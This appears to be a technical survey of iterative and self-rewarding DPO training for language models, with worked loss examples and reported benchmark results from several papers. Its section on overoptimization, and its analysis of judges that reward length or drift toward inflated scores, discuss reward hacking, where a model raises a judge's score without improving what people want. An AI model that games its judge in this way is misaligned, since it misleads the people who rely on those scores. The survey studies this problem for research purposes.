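# Iterative, Online and Self-Rewarding Preference Optimization: Reported Gains and Plateaus

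## How preference training is repeated in rounds

Iterative preference optimization is a family of methods for training large language models on comparisons between answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge ranks them, and a training step makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called a round, and the model before the first round is called the seed model. The methods took their present form in late 2023 and are known as iterative DPO, online DPO or, when the model acts as its own judge, self-rewarding training.

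### Demonstrations, pairs and judges

A newly pretrained language model has learned to continue text, which is different from answering questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes alongside the later stages. Engineers collect thousands of prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. SFT gives every word of every demonstration the same weight, so it carries no information about what a bad answer looks like.

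A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, but collecting their labels is slow and expensive, and *BPO* (2024) points out that hiring people to label new answers at every training step is impractical. Repeated training therefore relies on automatic judges.

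One kind of judge is a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that gives each answer a single score. Engineers fit it to human comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Another kind is an LLM judge, an ordinary chat model that receives the prompt, the answers and grading instructions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested such judges on comparing two answers, grading one answer alone and grading against a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer.

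A training judge ranks the answers the model learns from, and a benchmark judge scores the finished system. The same kind of model can serve as both.

### The DPO loss, term by term

Before 2023, the standard way to learn from preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers fitted a reward model, then trained the language model to get a high reward, with a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving away from a frozen copy of itself called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model.

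Their starting point is that the penalized objective has a known best solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer the probability that the reference model gave it, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, the same formula turns any trained model into a reward: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Under Bradley–Terry only the difference between two rewards matters, so the prompt term cancels. That leaves the probability that the model's implied reward assigns to the recorded preference, and direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

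loss = −log σ( β × (C − R) )

C is the chosen answer's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. R is the same difference for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The smaller β is, the further a given reward can move the model from the reference model.

Suppose β = 0.1, a common setting, and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 relative to the reference model and lowered the rejected answer's by 2. The chosen answer is then about 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a seventh as probable. So C = 5, R = −2, and the margin is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Since σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67, the model's implied reward gives the recorded preference a 67% chance, and the loss is −log 0.67 ≈ 0.40.

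The remaining 0.33 is this pair's weight in the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model. (The whole gradient is also multiplied by β.) At the start of training, when the model and the reference model are identical, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. If the two answers had moved the wrong way, with C at −2 and R at 5, the loss would be 1.10 and the weight 0.67. The weight therefore shrinks for pairs that the model already orders correctly and grows for pairs that it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

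The loss depends only on the gap between C and R. If the chosen answer fell by 1 and the rejected answer fell by 8, the margin would also be 0.7, so DPO can reduce its loss while making the chosen answer less probable. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term that directly rewards probability on the chosen answer to prevent this.

### The loop

One round has four steps.

1. Sample: the current model writes several answers to each prompt.
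2. Rank: the training judge scores the answers. Usually the best and the worst form the pair, and the others go unused.
3. Train: DPO runs on the new pairs, often for a single pass.
4. Reset: the newly trained model becomes the reference model, and the next round begins.

Researchers can choose how many answers to sample per prompt. The early experiments at Meta used four, and the iterative DPO runs in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) used eight.

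The reset in the fourth step changes what the loop optimizes. It returns C and R to zero, so every new pair starts at a loss of 0.69 however far the model has already moved from the seed model. If each round reached its optimum against the same reward, three rounds would multiply the seed model's probabilities by exp(3 × reward/β), the same result as a single round with β cut to a third. Real rounds may not reach their optimum, but the model can still drift further from the seed model with each reset, because no term in the loss ties it to the seed model any longer.

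Researchers disagree on whether to reset the reference model between rounds. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the initial model as the reference throughout and remark that resetting it resembles maximizing reward with no penalty for moving away from the initial model. *BPO* argues instead that the loss should hold the model close to whichever model wrote the training answers, because those are the answers the judge has scored.

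Fu and Xue (2026) argue in *TPMM-DPO* that the reset can carry mistakes forward, because a model distorted by wrong labels in one round becomes the reference for the next. In their three-round experiment on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, plain iterative DPO peaked in the second round and dropped in the third. They had deliberately swapped the labels on 10% of the pairs, so the same drop might not occur with cleaner labels.

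Most designs start each round from the last round's model, but a round can also restart from the initial model and train it on the newest pairs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested both designs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with trained-in personas, using each round's starting model as the reference model. In the runs that restarted, the two tested persona traits did not grow stronger over the rounds. Restarting prevents errors in the weights from passing between rounds, though errors in the pairs can still carry over.

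### Offline, iterative and online training

The loop sits between two other ways of using DPO. They differ in how often the model writes new answers.

| | Offline | Iterative | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| When new pairs appear | Once, before training | Once a round | Every few training steps |
| Which model writes the answers | Often the seed model, sometimes other models | The model from the previous round | The model as it stands during training |
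| Reference model | Seed model | Usually the previous round's model | Fixed, or updated along the way |

Standard DPO is offline. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online method by Guo and colleagues in which, at each step, the current model writes two answers and an LLM judge picks the better one.

Fresh pairs should help partly because they come from the model being trained. A pair from another model may contrast two answers that the current model would hardly ever write, and lowering the probability of an already improbable answer changes little. Fresh pairs also let the judge rank what the model does now. If training gives the model a new bad habit, the judge can mark it down in newly sampled answers, but fixed pairs contain no example of it. Xiong and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that guaranteeing the best model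 from a fixed dataset would require data covering the whole space of prompts and answers, which grows exponentially with answer length.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that comparing pairs of answers from the current model can only sort behaviour the model already shows. If the model almost never produces a good answer to some kind of question, ranking its answers will not reveal one.

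In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one seed model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and varied how often they refreshed the model that writes the answers, from never (offline) to every training step. On general instructions, with a separate reward model as training judge and GPT-4 as benchmark judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.3% for the seed model, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% with a refresh every ten steps and 83.1% with a refresh at every step. With GPT-4o as benchmark judge, all the scores were lower, but the gap between offline and refreshed training was just as clear, with 38.3% for offline DPO, 59.4% for a refresh every ten steps and 60.1% for a refresh at every step.

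On 500 competition mathematics problems, with a program checking the training answers, accuracy was 47.4% for the seed model, 53.7% after offline training, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 steps and 58.7% with a refresh at every step. Refreshing clearly helps, but very frequent refreshing adds little more. The standard errors are about one point, so the last two figures in each series are indistinguishable.

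The instruction runs lasted 1,500 steps, which at one refresh every ten steps allows up to 150 small updates of the answer-writing model. A typical iterative run has a handful of large updates, each a full pass over its pairs. The experiment shows that training on stale pairs worsens results, but it does not show whether a fourth or fifth large round still helps.

### Where iterative DPO came from

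The term "iterative DPO" comes from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues at Meta, 2023). The paper mainly proposes a different loss, which it applies iteratively, and it extends DPO in the same way for comparison. The team took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on 10,000 demonstrations and trained it with DPO on human preferences over answers to another 10,000 instructions. This model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions. The team used a fixed reward model to pick the best and worst answer to each, then trained again from the SFT model on the old and new pairs together.

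An LLM judge preferred the model to OpenAI's older Davinci-003 on 36.7% of test prompts after SFT, 50.2% after DPO on the human pairs and 53.6% after the added round. Xu and colleagues count two iterations, but the model trains on its own answers only in the second, so the run contains a single round. Most of the improvement came before that round. The final 3.4-point gain can't be attributed to the new answers alone, because the second stage also used new prompts.

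Repeated training is older than iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues credit the Cringe loss of 2022, a method for learning from examples marked good or bad, with first showing that repeated alignment training works well. In 2023, ReST and RAFT trained models repeatedly on the highest-scoring of their own answers, without pairing them with rejected ones. In December of that year, Xiong and colleagues developed an iterative form of DPO, starting from theory, at the same time as the Meta team. *Reasons to Reject?*, from the same month, reported an early sign of a plateau. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model learned from written criticism of its own answers, 1,000 prompts at a time, and stopped improving at the fifth iteration.

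All the preference-based schemes of that year took their rankings from outside the model. A month later, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also trained in repeated rounds but had the model judge its own responses. Their "iteration 1" is a supervised warm-up, so their "iteration 3" is the model after two rounds of preference training.

### Overoptimization

A judge's score is a stand-in for what people want. Researchers call the score that training optimizes the proxy reward, and the score that represents what people actually want the gold reward. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of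 human judges and trained much smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized language models against a proxy model, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

DPO has no explicit reward model, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference methods. The paper's own contribution is a cap on the achievable gain, which grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the distance the model has moved from its starting point and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Further rounds against a frozen reward model keep the training data current with freshly sampled pairs and can increase the distance, but they add no comparisons to the reward model's training, so at some point the second quantity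 becomes the limit. The new answers also drift away from the kind the reward model learned to score.

### Three benchmarks

Most studies of repeated preference training report one or more of three automatic tests.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the results give the model's win rate. Because the judge favours long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

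*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts that users typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the tested model's answers with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, judging each pair in both orders, and a statistical model turns the verdicts into a win rate.

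MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 usually grades each answer out of 10 without comparing it to another model's answer.

None of the three benchmarks uses human judges, although all were built to track human votes, and their known flaws limit how far a small gain can be trusted. A rising benchmark score is therefore only indirect evidence of a rising gold reward, especially when the training judge and the benchmark judge have the same preferences. Evidence on repeated training needs to show whether gains continue from round to round or reach a plateau, where another round adds no more than measurement noise. It also needs to show whether the gains reflect what people want or only what the judge rewards.

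## Runs in which the model supplies its own training signal

A frozen reward model does not improve while the language model trains against it. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained is also the judge, so it can use any skill it gains in one round to score answers in the next. But if it is wrong about what makes a good answer, its preference pairs will reflect that error and the next round will reinforce it. Whether the loop improves the model depends on how good its judgements are at the start and how each round changes them.

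### Self-rewarding at 70 billion parameters

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B, which had no fine-tuning, and first gave it supervised training on two small sets of examples. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them. The model learned to answer prompts from 3,200 prompts paired with their top-ranked answers, and to grade answers from 1,630 worked examples of grading.

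Open Assistant contains rankings but no written evaluations, so the team had to generate the judgements. A model trained only on the 3,200 answers graded the ranked answers, and the team kept the judgements whose scores agreed with the human order. Many of these gave a score of 4, the most common score, so the team discarded some of them.

The grading instructions are an additive five-point rubric. An answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for dealing usefully with its basic elements. The fourth is for a clear, well-organized answer written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total. Before any training in judging, the model put 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did when it used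 this rubric, compared with 26.6% when it used an older one that asked it to pick from five described levels of quality.

In each round, the current model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times, and the team averaged the three grades. Averaging separates answers that a single grade would leave tied. For example, grades of 4, 4 and 5 average 4.33, while three 4s average 4. The team dropped any prompt whose best and worst answers had equal averages and trained the model on the remaining pairs using DPO with β = 0.1. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

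The training also relied on two other models. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts in advance by imitating sample prompts. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers from successive checkpoints, and the team used its verdicts to decide when to stop training. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that many methods with self-trained judges also keep some outside input, whether a supervised start, human-written prompts or a human-designed judging format.

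| | After warm-up | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (no length control) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's agreement with human order of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
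| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The two rounds added 5.4 and 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, with no sign of a plateau yet. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to 256 other prompts. The round 1 model beat the warm-up model on 55.5% of these prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the round 2 model beat the round 1 model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The remaining prompts were ties, in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

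The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and these win rates aren't corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Yuan and colleagues say that length may be a factor. We therefore can't tell from the win rates whether the answers got better or just longer.

Three of the paper's authors also compared each model's answers with those of a plain SFT model on 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer, and a majority vote decided each comparison. Later models had larger leads over the SFT model, which agrees with GPT-4's judgments. But 50 prompts is a small sample, the raters were judging their own work, and people can prefer long answers too.

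A rise in judging accuracy would make the loop more than a way of exploiting a fixed judge, but the measured rise is small. Accuracy rose 3.0 points over two rounds, after the 1,630 worked judgements had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7% before the first round. The held-out set has about 190 prompts with around three ranked answers each, or roughly 500 pairs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost two points. Other measures of agreement with the human rankings also rose slightly, except that the share of top-scored answers that people also ranked best fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in round 2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judges better because it follows instructions better in general, and judging is itself an instruction-following task.

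A second version of the run, without those worked judgements, shows how much the loop depended on them. The model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give clustered at 4. Most prompts produced no usable pair, and the team collected only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The models still improved on the SFT model, but they performed far worse than those from the main run, and the gap widened in the second round.

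The last three rows of the table move in the opposite direction from the first two. Scores fell in both rounds on seven of the nine standard benchmarks, including common-sense tests that the table omits, while one stayed flat and one rose slightly. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained and offer two reasons for the drops. The training prompts resemble Open Assistant's, which seldom exercise these skills, and several of the benchmarks select the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability, which has little to do with writing a good reply. The scores on GSM8K and Natural Questions also stayed above those of the base Llama 2. Even so, each round weakened some abilities that the model's own rubric did not measure.

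*Self-Rewarding Language Models* calls its results preliminary and says that the improvement in judging "likely saturates in realistic scenarios". Its experiments covered only two rounds on one model, so they could not show where the improvement would level off.

### Adding a judge of the judge

In the 70B run, preference training taught the model only to answer, and its judging improved as a by-product. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that without direct training, the model's judging would soon limit the gains, so they trained that skill too, using the same model in a third role they call the meta-judge.

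Meta-Rewarding Language Models started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a much smaller model than the Llama 2 70B used in Self-Rewarding Language Models. Because the smaller model was already tuned for chat, its initial fine-tuning used only example judgements from the earlier paper. It then went through four rounds of training, each with 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 that Yuan's team had generated. In every round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer eleven times on the five-point rubric. The average grades determined which answers formed the pairs for training the model to answer.

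The method builds preference pairs for training the judge from the disagreements among those eleven grades. For each prompt, it takes the answer whose grades varied most. The meta-judge compares every two judgements of that answer and picks the one that applies the rubric more accurately. It sees each pair in both orders, because language models often favour one position, and a win from the favoured position counts for less. If the judgement in first place wins 60% of the time overall, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. The method then rates the judgements with a system like the one that ranks chess players, and pairs the highest-rated judgement, as chosen, with the lowest-rated, as rejected.

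The paper also introduced a way to stop answers growing longer. The earlier method always paired the highest score with the lowest, which lets a judge with a taste for length lengthen the answers every round. The new rule treats answers with similar scores as equally good. A setting ρ between 0 and 1 defines how similar they must be:

- The top tier runs from (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score up to the highest score.
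- The bottom tier runs from the lowest score up to (1 − ρ) × lowest score + ρ × highest score.

The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier.

Suppose four answers have average scores of 4.8, 4.6, 4.2 and 3.0, and ρ is 0.4. The top tier starts at 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 4.08, so the first three answers qualify. The bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 3.72, so it contains only the last answer. If the answer with 4.2 is the shortest of the top three, it becomes the chosen one, although another scored 0.6 points higher. With ρ at 0, the rule reduces to the old one, and the answer with 4.8 would be chosen regardless of length.

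As a control, Wu and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding on the same starting model, also with length control but without judge training.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: meta-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: self-rewarding | Arena-Hard: meta-rewarding (95% interval) | Arena-Hard: self-rewarding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After warm-up | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% (22.2–26.0) | 24.2% (22.2–26.0) |
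| Round 1 | 27.85% | 26.93% | 25.1% (23.2–26.9) | 23.2% (21.5–25.1) |
| Round 2 | 32.66% | 30.38% | 27.4% (25.4–29.4) | 26.3% (24.2–28.6) |
| Round 3 | 35.45% | 34.87% | 27.6% (25.3–30.2) | 28.2% (26.2–30.1) |
| Round 4 | 39.44% | 35.49% | 29.1% (26.8–31.2) | 27.3% (25.3–29.5) |

The original Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 22.92% on AlpacaEval 2 and 20.6% on Arena-Hard, so the warm-up alone accounted for 3.6 of the 8.5 points that meta-rewarding gained on Arena-Hard. The average answer stayed near 2,000 characters on AlpacaEval in both runs, so length can't explain these gains, though it might explain those of the 70B model.

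The control plateaued on AlpacaEval 2 in its fourth round, gaining 0.6 points after a gain of 4.5 in the third, while meta-rewarding kept improving. The evidence for the meta-judge comes largely from that final round. After three rounds the two runs were 0.6 points apart, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for a win rate near 39% on 805 prompts. On Arena-Hard the control was slightly ahead after the third round, and the intervals for the fourth overlap. Both runs clearly improved on their starting point, but the evidence that training the judge made the difference is weaker.

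The two runs also had different settings. Meta-rewarding used ρ = 0 in round 1, 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3, and 0.4 in round 4. The control used 0 for the first three rounds and 0.1 in the last. In every round, the team trained for ten epochs (passes over the pairs), then picked a checkpoint, often a different one for each run. They also tried the control's fourth round with ρ = 0.3, which gave 35.83% instead of 35.49%, so stricter length control in the last round would not have closed the gap. They report no such test for the earlier rounds.

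### How the judge saturated

Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2. In rounds 3 and 4 the model trained on pairs of answers alone, because the meta-judge had developed a bias toward higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63.04% of the time in round 1 and 97.68% of the time in round 2.

If the judgement with the higher score nearly always wins, DPO trains the model to score more generously. After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Both averages are for answers from the same original model, so better answers can't account for the increase. As scores approach the maximum, the gap between the best and worst answers' scores shrinks, and pairs built from those answers carry less information.

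The judge partly avoided the ceiling by giving fractional scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these scores still separate answers of different quality. The meta-judge's position bias also grew. When two judgements gave the same score, its preference for one position rose from 47.79% in the first round, a negligible bias, to 87.75% in the second.

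Agreement with people rises and falls in the same way. On Open Assistant's human rankings, the meta-rewarding judge agreed with the human order 63.20% of the time after the warm-up, 57.73% after round 1 and 66.64% after round 2. Agreement then fell to 63.35% and 62.96%, about where it started. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's own answers becoming less and less like the human answers in the test.

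Judge training seems to have made agreement with GPT-4 improve sooner without raising its final level. Each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers from the original model, and GPT-4 then compared the two. GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarding judge 60.06% of the time after round 1 and 64.50% after round 4. The control model, which was not trained as a judge, reached 64.44%.

A model can gain 14 points on AlpacaEval 2 in four rounds without its judge improving when measured against human rankings. One explanation is that a weak judge is enough, because training on thousands of slightly reliable pairs still helps on average. Another is that training mostly taught the model a style that both its own rubric and GPT-4 reward. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and no human raters evaluated the finished models.

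### Reading a score from the model's probabilities

Whole-number grades cause many of these difficulties, since a language model often gives two different answers the same grade. Implicit Preference Optimization (*IPO*; Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) computes a finer score from the model's probabilities. It asks the model a yes/no question about an answer, such as whether a piece of code is correct and does what the user asked. The score is the probability that the model's first word is "Yes", divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". In one example, a correct program for computing Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67, and a version with one wrong line scored 0.35.

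On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the yes/no score chose the right answer 69% of the time for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 78% for Mistral 7B Instruct. The five-point rubric got 32% and 17%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the evaluation probably counted ties as errors. If so, the comparison mainly shows how rarely the rubric separates two answers when a small model applies it. The yes/no score depends heavily on the question. When the researchers swapped in questions meant for another kind of task, accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 78% to 58%.

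They then trained with DPO for one round on 4,000 prompts, choosing the best and worst of four answers by the yes/no score. Mistral 7B Instruct's average on five benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 54.4. The 50.8 is calculated from the individual scores, which do not match the paper's printed average of 53.50. Training on pairs from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 53.1, and training on the five-point rubric gave 48.0, lower than before training. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the reward model did better than the yes/no score, at 14.9 against 13.2. Each comparison used one random seed and 500 questions per benchmark. The study ran only one round, so it does not show whether the finer score would delay a plateau.

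### Using the reward that DPO leaves behind

DPO provides another score without any written judgement, because a DPO-trained model already carries an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training made more probable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this quantity to rank new answers, and call the method DICE. (An even simpler self-reward, the plain log-probability of the answer, is the one that the theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses.)

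DICE needs a model already trained with DPO, so its starting point includes outside preferences. The two starting models were Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B, both trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt.

Two corrections to the implicit reward were necessary, the first of them for length. Without adjustment, the answers it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. The team subtracted a penalty for every character and tuned it until the average difference was close to zero. This penalty accounted for most of the first-round gain. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.69% to only 13.32% with neither correction, and to 18.88% with the length penalty alone. Doubling the penalty cut the answers to less than half their length and lowered the score to 14.40%.

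The second correction mixes some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into every round, so that the model does not train only on its own judgments. The best mixture was half original pairs for Zephyr and one tenth for Llama 3, where leaving them out made little difference. The team compared DICE with self-judging on the five-point rubric, starting from the same models and without any warm-up in judging.

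| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama 3 8B, rubric | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr 7B, rubric | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |

The DICE researchers tuned β and the mixture of old and new pairs on AlpacaEval 2, which tends to inflate scores there. But Llama 3 also improved on Arena-Hard over the first two rounds, from 22.32% to 33.52% and then 39.13%, with a Mistral model as judge. All scores fell in the third round, when DICE lost about seven points on both models and the rubric run on Llama 3 ended below its starting point.

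Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that the drop came from their prompts, because they reused one fixed set in every round while other projects drew new ones. The control run in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is consistent with this, since its model judged its own answers to new prompts for four rounds without a drop. However, that model also had a warm-up in judging and graded each answer eleven times, which could explain the result instead.

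The way the reward is constructed may also contribute to the fall. In the first round, the implicit reward reflects what the model learned from GPT-4's preferences. In the second, it compares the round 1 model with its predecessor, so it reflects what the model learned from pairs that it mostly ranked itself. Each further round moves the reward further from GPT-4's preferences, which enter only through the old pairs in the mixture. In a test of its quality, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. But the test used answers from the first round, before the reward had moved away from GPT-4's preferences.

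### Treating the model's own answers as the worse ones

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) builds preference pairs without scoring answers. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the current model answer the prompts in an ordinary SFT dataset. In every pair, the dataset's answer is chosen and the model's is rejected. The loss is the same as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference.

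In the paper's example, the dataset's answer to a question about commuting in Southampton includes a disclaimer that it has no current data. The model initially invented precise percentages, but after one round it described the city's transport without made-up figures.

The method has a built-in end point. Once the model writes answers that match the dataset's in distribution, chosen and rejected answers are interchangeable and the loss has nothing more to teach. The paper proves this, and it also gives a formula for one round of perfect training, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

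old probability × (dataset probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

where λ plays the same role as β in DPO. With λ = 2, the new probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the old one and the dataset's, so every round halves the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. Gains that start large and shrink steadily are what this version of the theory predicts.

Chen, Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, after SFT, on 50,000 prompts for four rounds, which the paper numbers 0 to 3. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.0. Training longer on the first round's pairs did not match the second round's score, so new answers from the model did help. The researchers conclude that improvement approaches zero by the last round and that the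 fixed target limits what the method can achieve.

The SPIN paper calls its target responses human, but they were selected from UltraChat, whose dialogues OpenAI's Turbo models generated. The ceiling in this experiment was therefore the quality of those models' responses. SPIN's plateau is easier to interpret than the others because it comes from the method's design, and better responses in the dataset would raise it.

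### What happens when the model's scores are wrong

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) examines the risk that a self-judging model reinforces its own mistakes. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues ran the method of Yuan and colleagues and a later variant for three rounds on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tracked how often a model's scores for its own answers agreed with those of GPT-5, the outside judge, and call this agreement self-reward fidelity.

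In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on safety questions and scored its own answers as good or bad. At the start, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the answers good, and the model's scores matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of training on the model's uncorrected scores raised these figures to 92.2% and 91.1%. Correcting many of the wrong scores before training brought the share of good answers to 95.6%.

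They then flipped some of the correct scores instead. With agreement lowered to 80.6%, three rounds raised the share of good answers by only 0.3 points. At 72.1% agreement the share fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% it fell to 11.6%. The boundary between improvement and decline was therefore close to where this model started. It lies elsewhere for other models and tasks, so 80% is not a general threshold.

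To separate the damage done by wrong labels alone from the damage added by the loop, Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with a frozen copy of the judge, keeping the first update identical. At 72.1% agreement, the share of good answers fell by a further 12.8 points between the first and third rounds when the model kept judging itself, and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. At 17.0% agreement, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Most of this decline came from training that changed the judge as well as the answers, since both use the same weights.

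*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gave the judge no training pairs of its own in rounds 3 and 4, but the judge still changed because training the model to answer updated the same weights it used for judging. The judge's agreement with human rankings fell in both rounds.

The control used artificial label errors and ran for only a few rounds. A real judge's mistakes are less random than flipped labels, and they may do more harm if they all favour the same bad habit. Larger models might score more accurately at the start and stay accurate for longer, but only one of these runs used a 70-billion-parameter model. That run, the original by Yuan and colleagues, stopped after two rounds and had no frozen judge for comparison.

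## Runs ranked by a separate reward model

A separate reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, and it can learn from far more comparisons than the language model does. It can also be small. In experiments with a method called AIPO, the comparison model PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) beat having the language model judge its own outputs.

The weakness of a frozen reward model is that new answers drift away from the kind it learned to score, sometimes very far. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier training run at Anthropic in which the model in training gave answers, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. Raising the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) by just 5% produces a ratio of about this size over a 500-token answer.

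### A fixed judge and a growing pool of pairs

Dong and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 850,000 preference pairs from ten public datasets. GPT-4 had labelled roughly 60% of those pairs, so some of the gain may come from preferences the reward model shares with the benchmark judge.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Llama 3 8B went through three rounds of DPO, each with 20,000 new prompts. The reward model ranked eight answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. Each round used all the pairs collected so far, with the SFT model as the reference throughout.

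The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.2% after SFT to 31.3% after the last round, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 5.6% to 29.1%. The paper shows the scores in between only in a chart. Offline DPO from the same SFT model reached 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.4% on Arena-Hard. That run used Nectar, an existing dataset with different prompts and labels, so the gap can't be attributed to repeated rounds alone.

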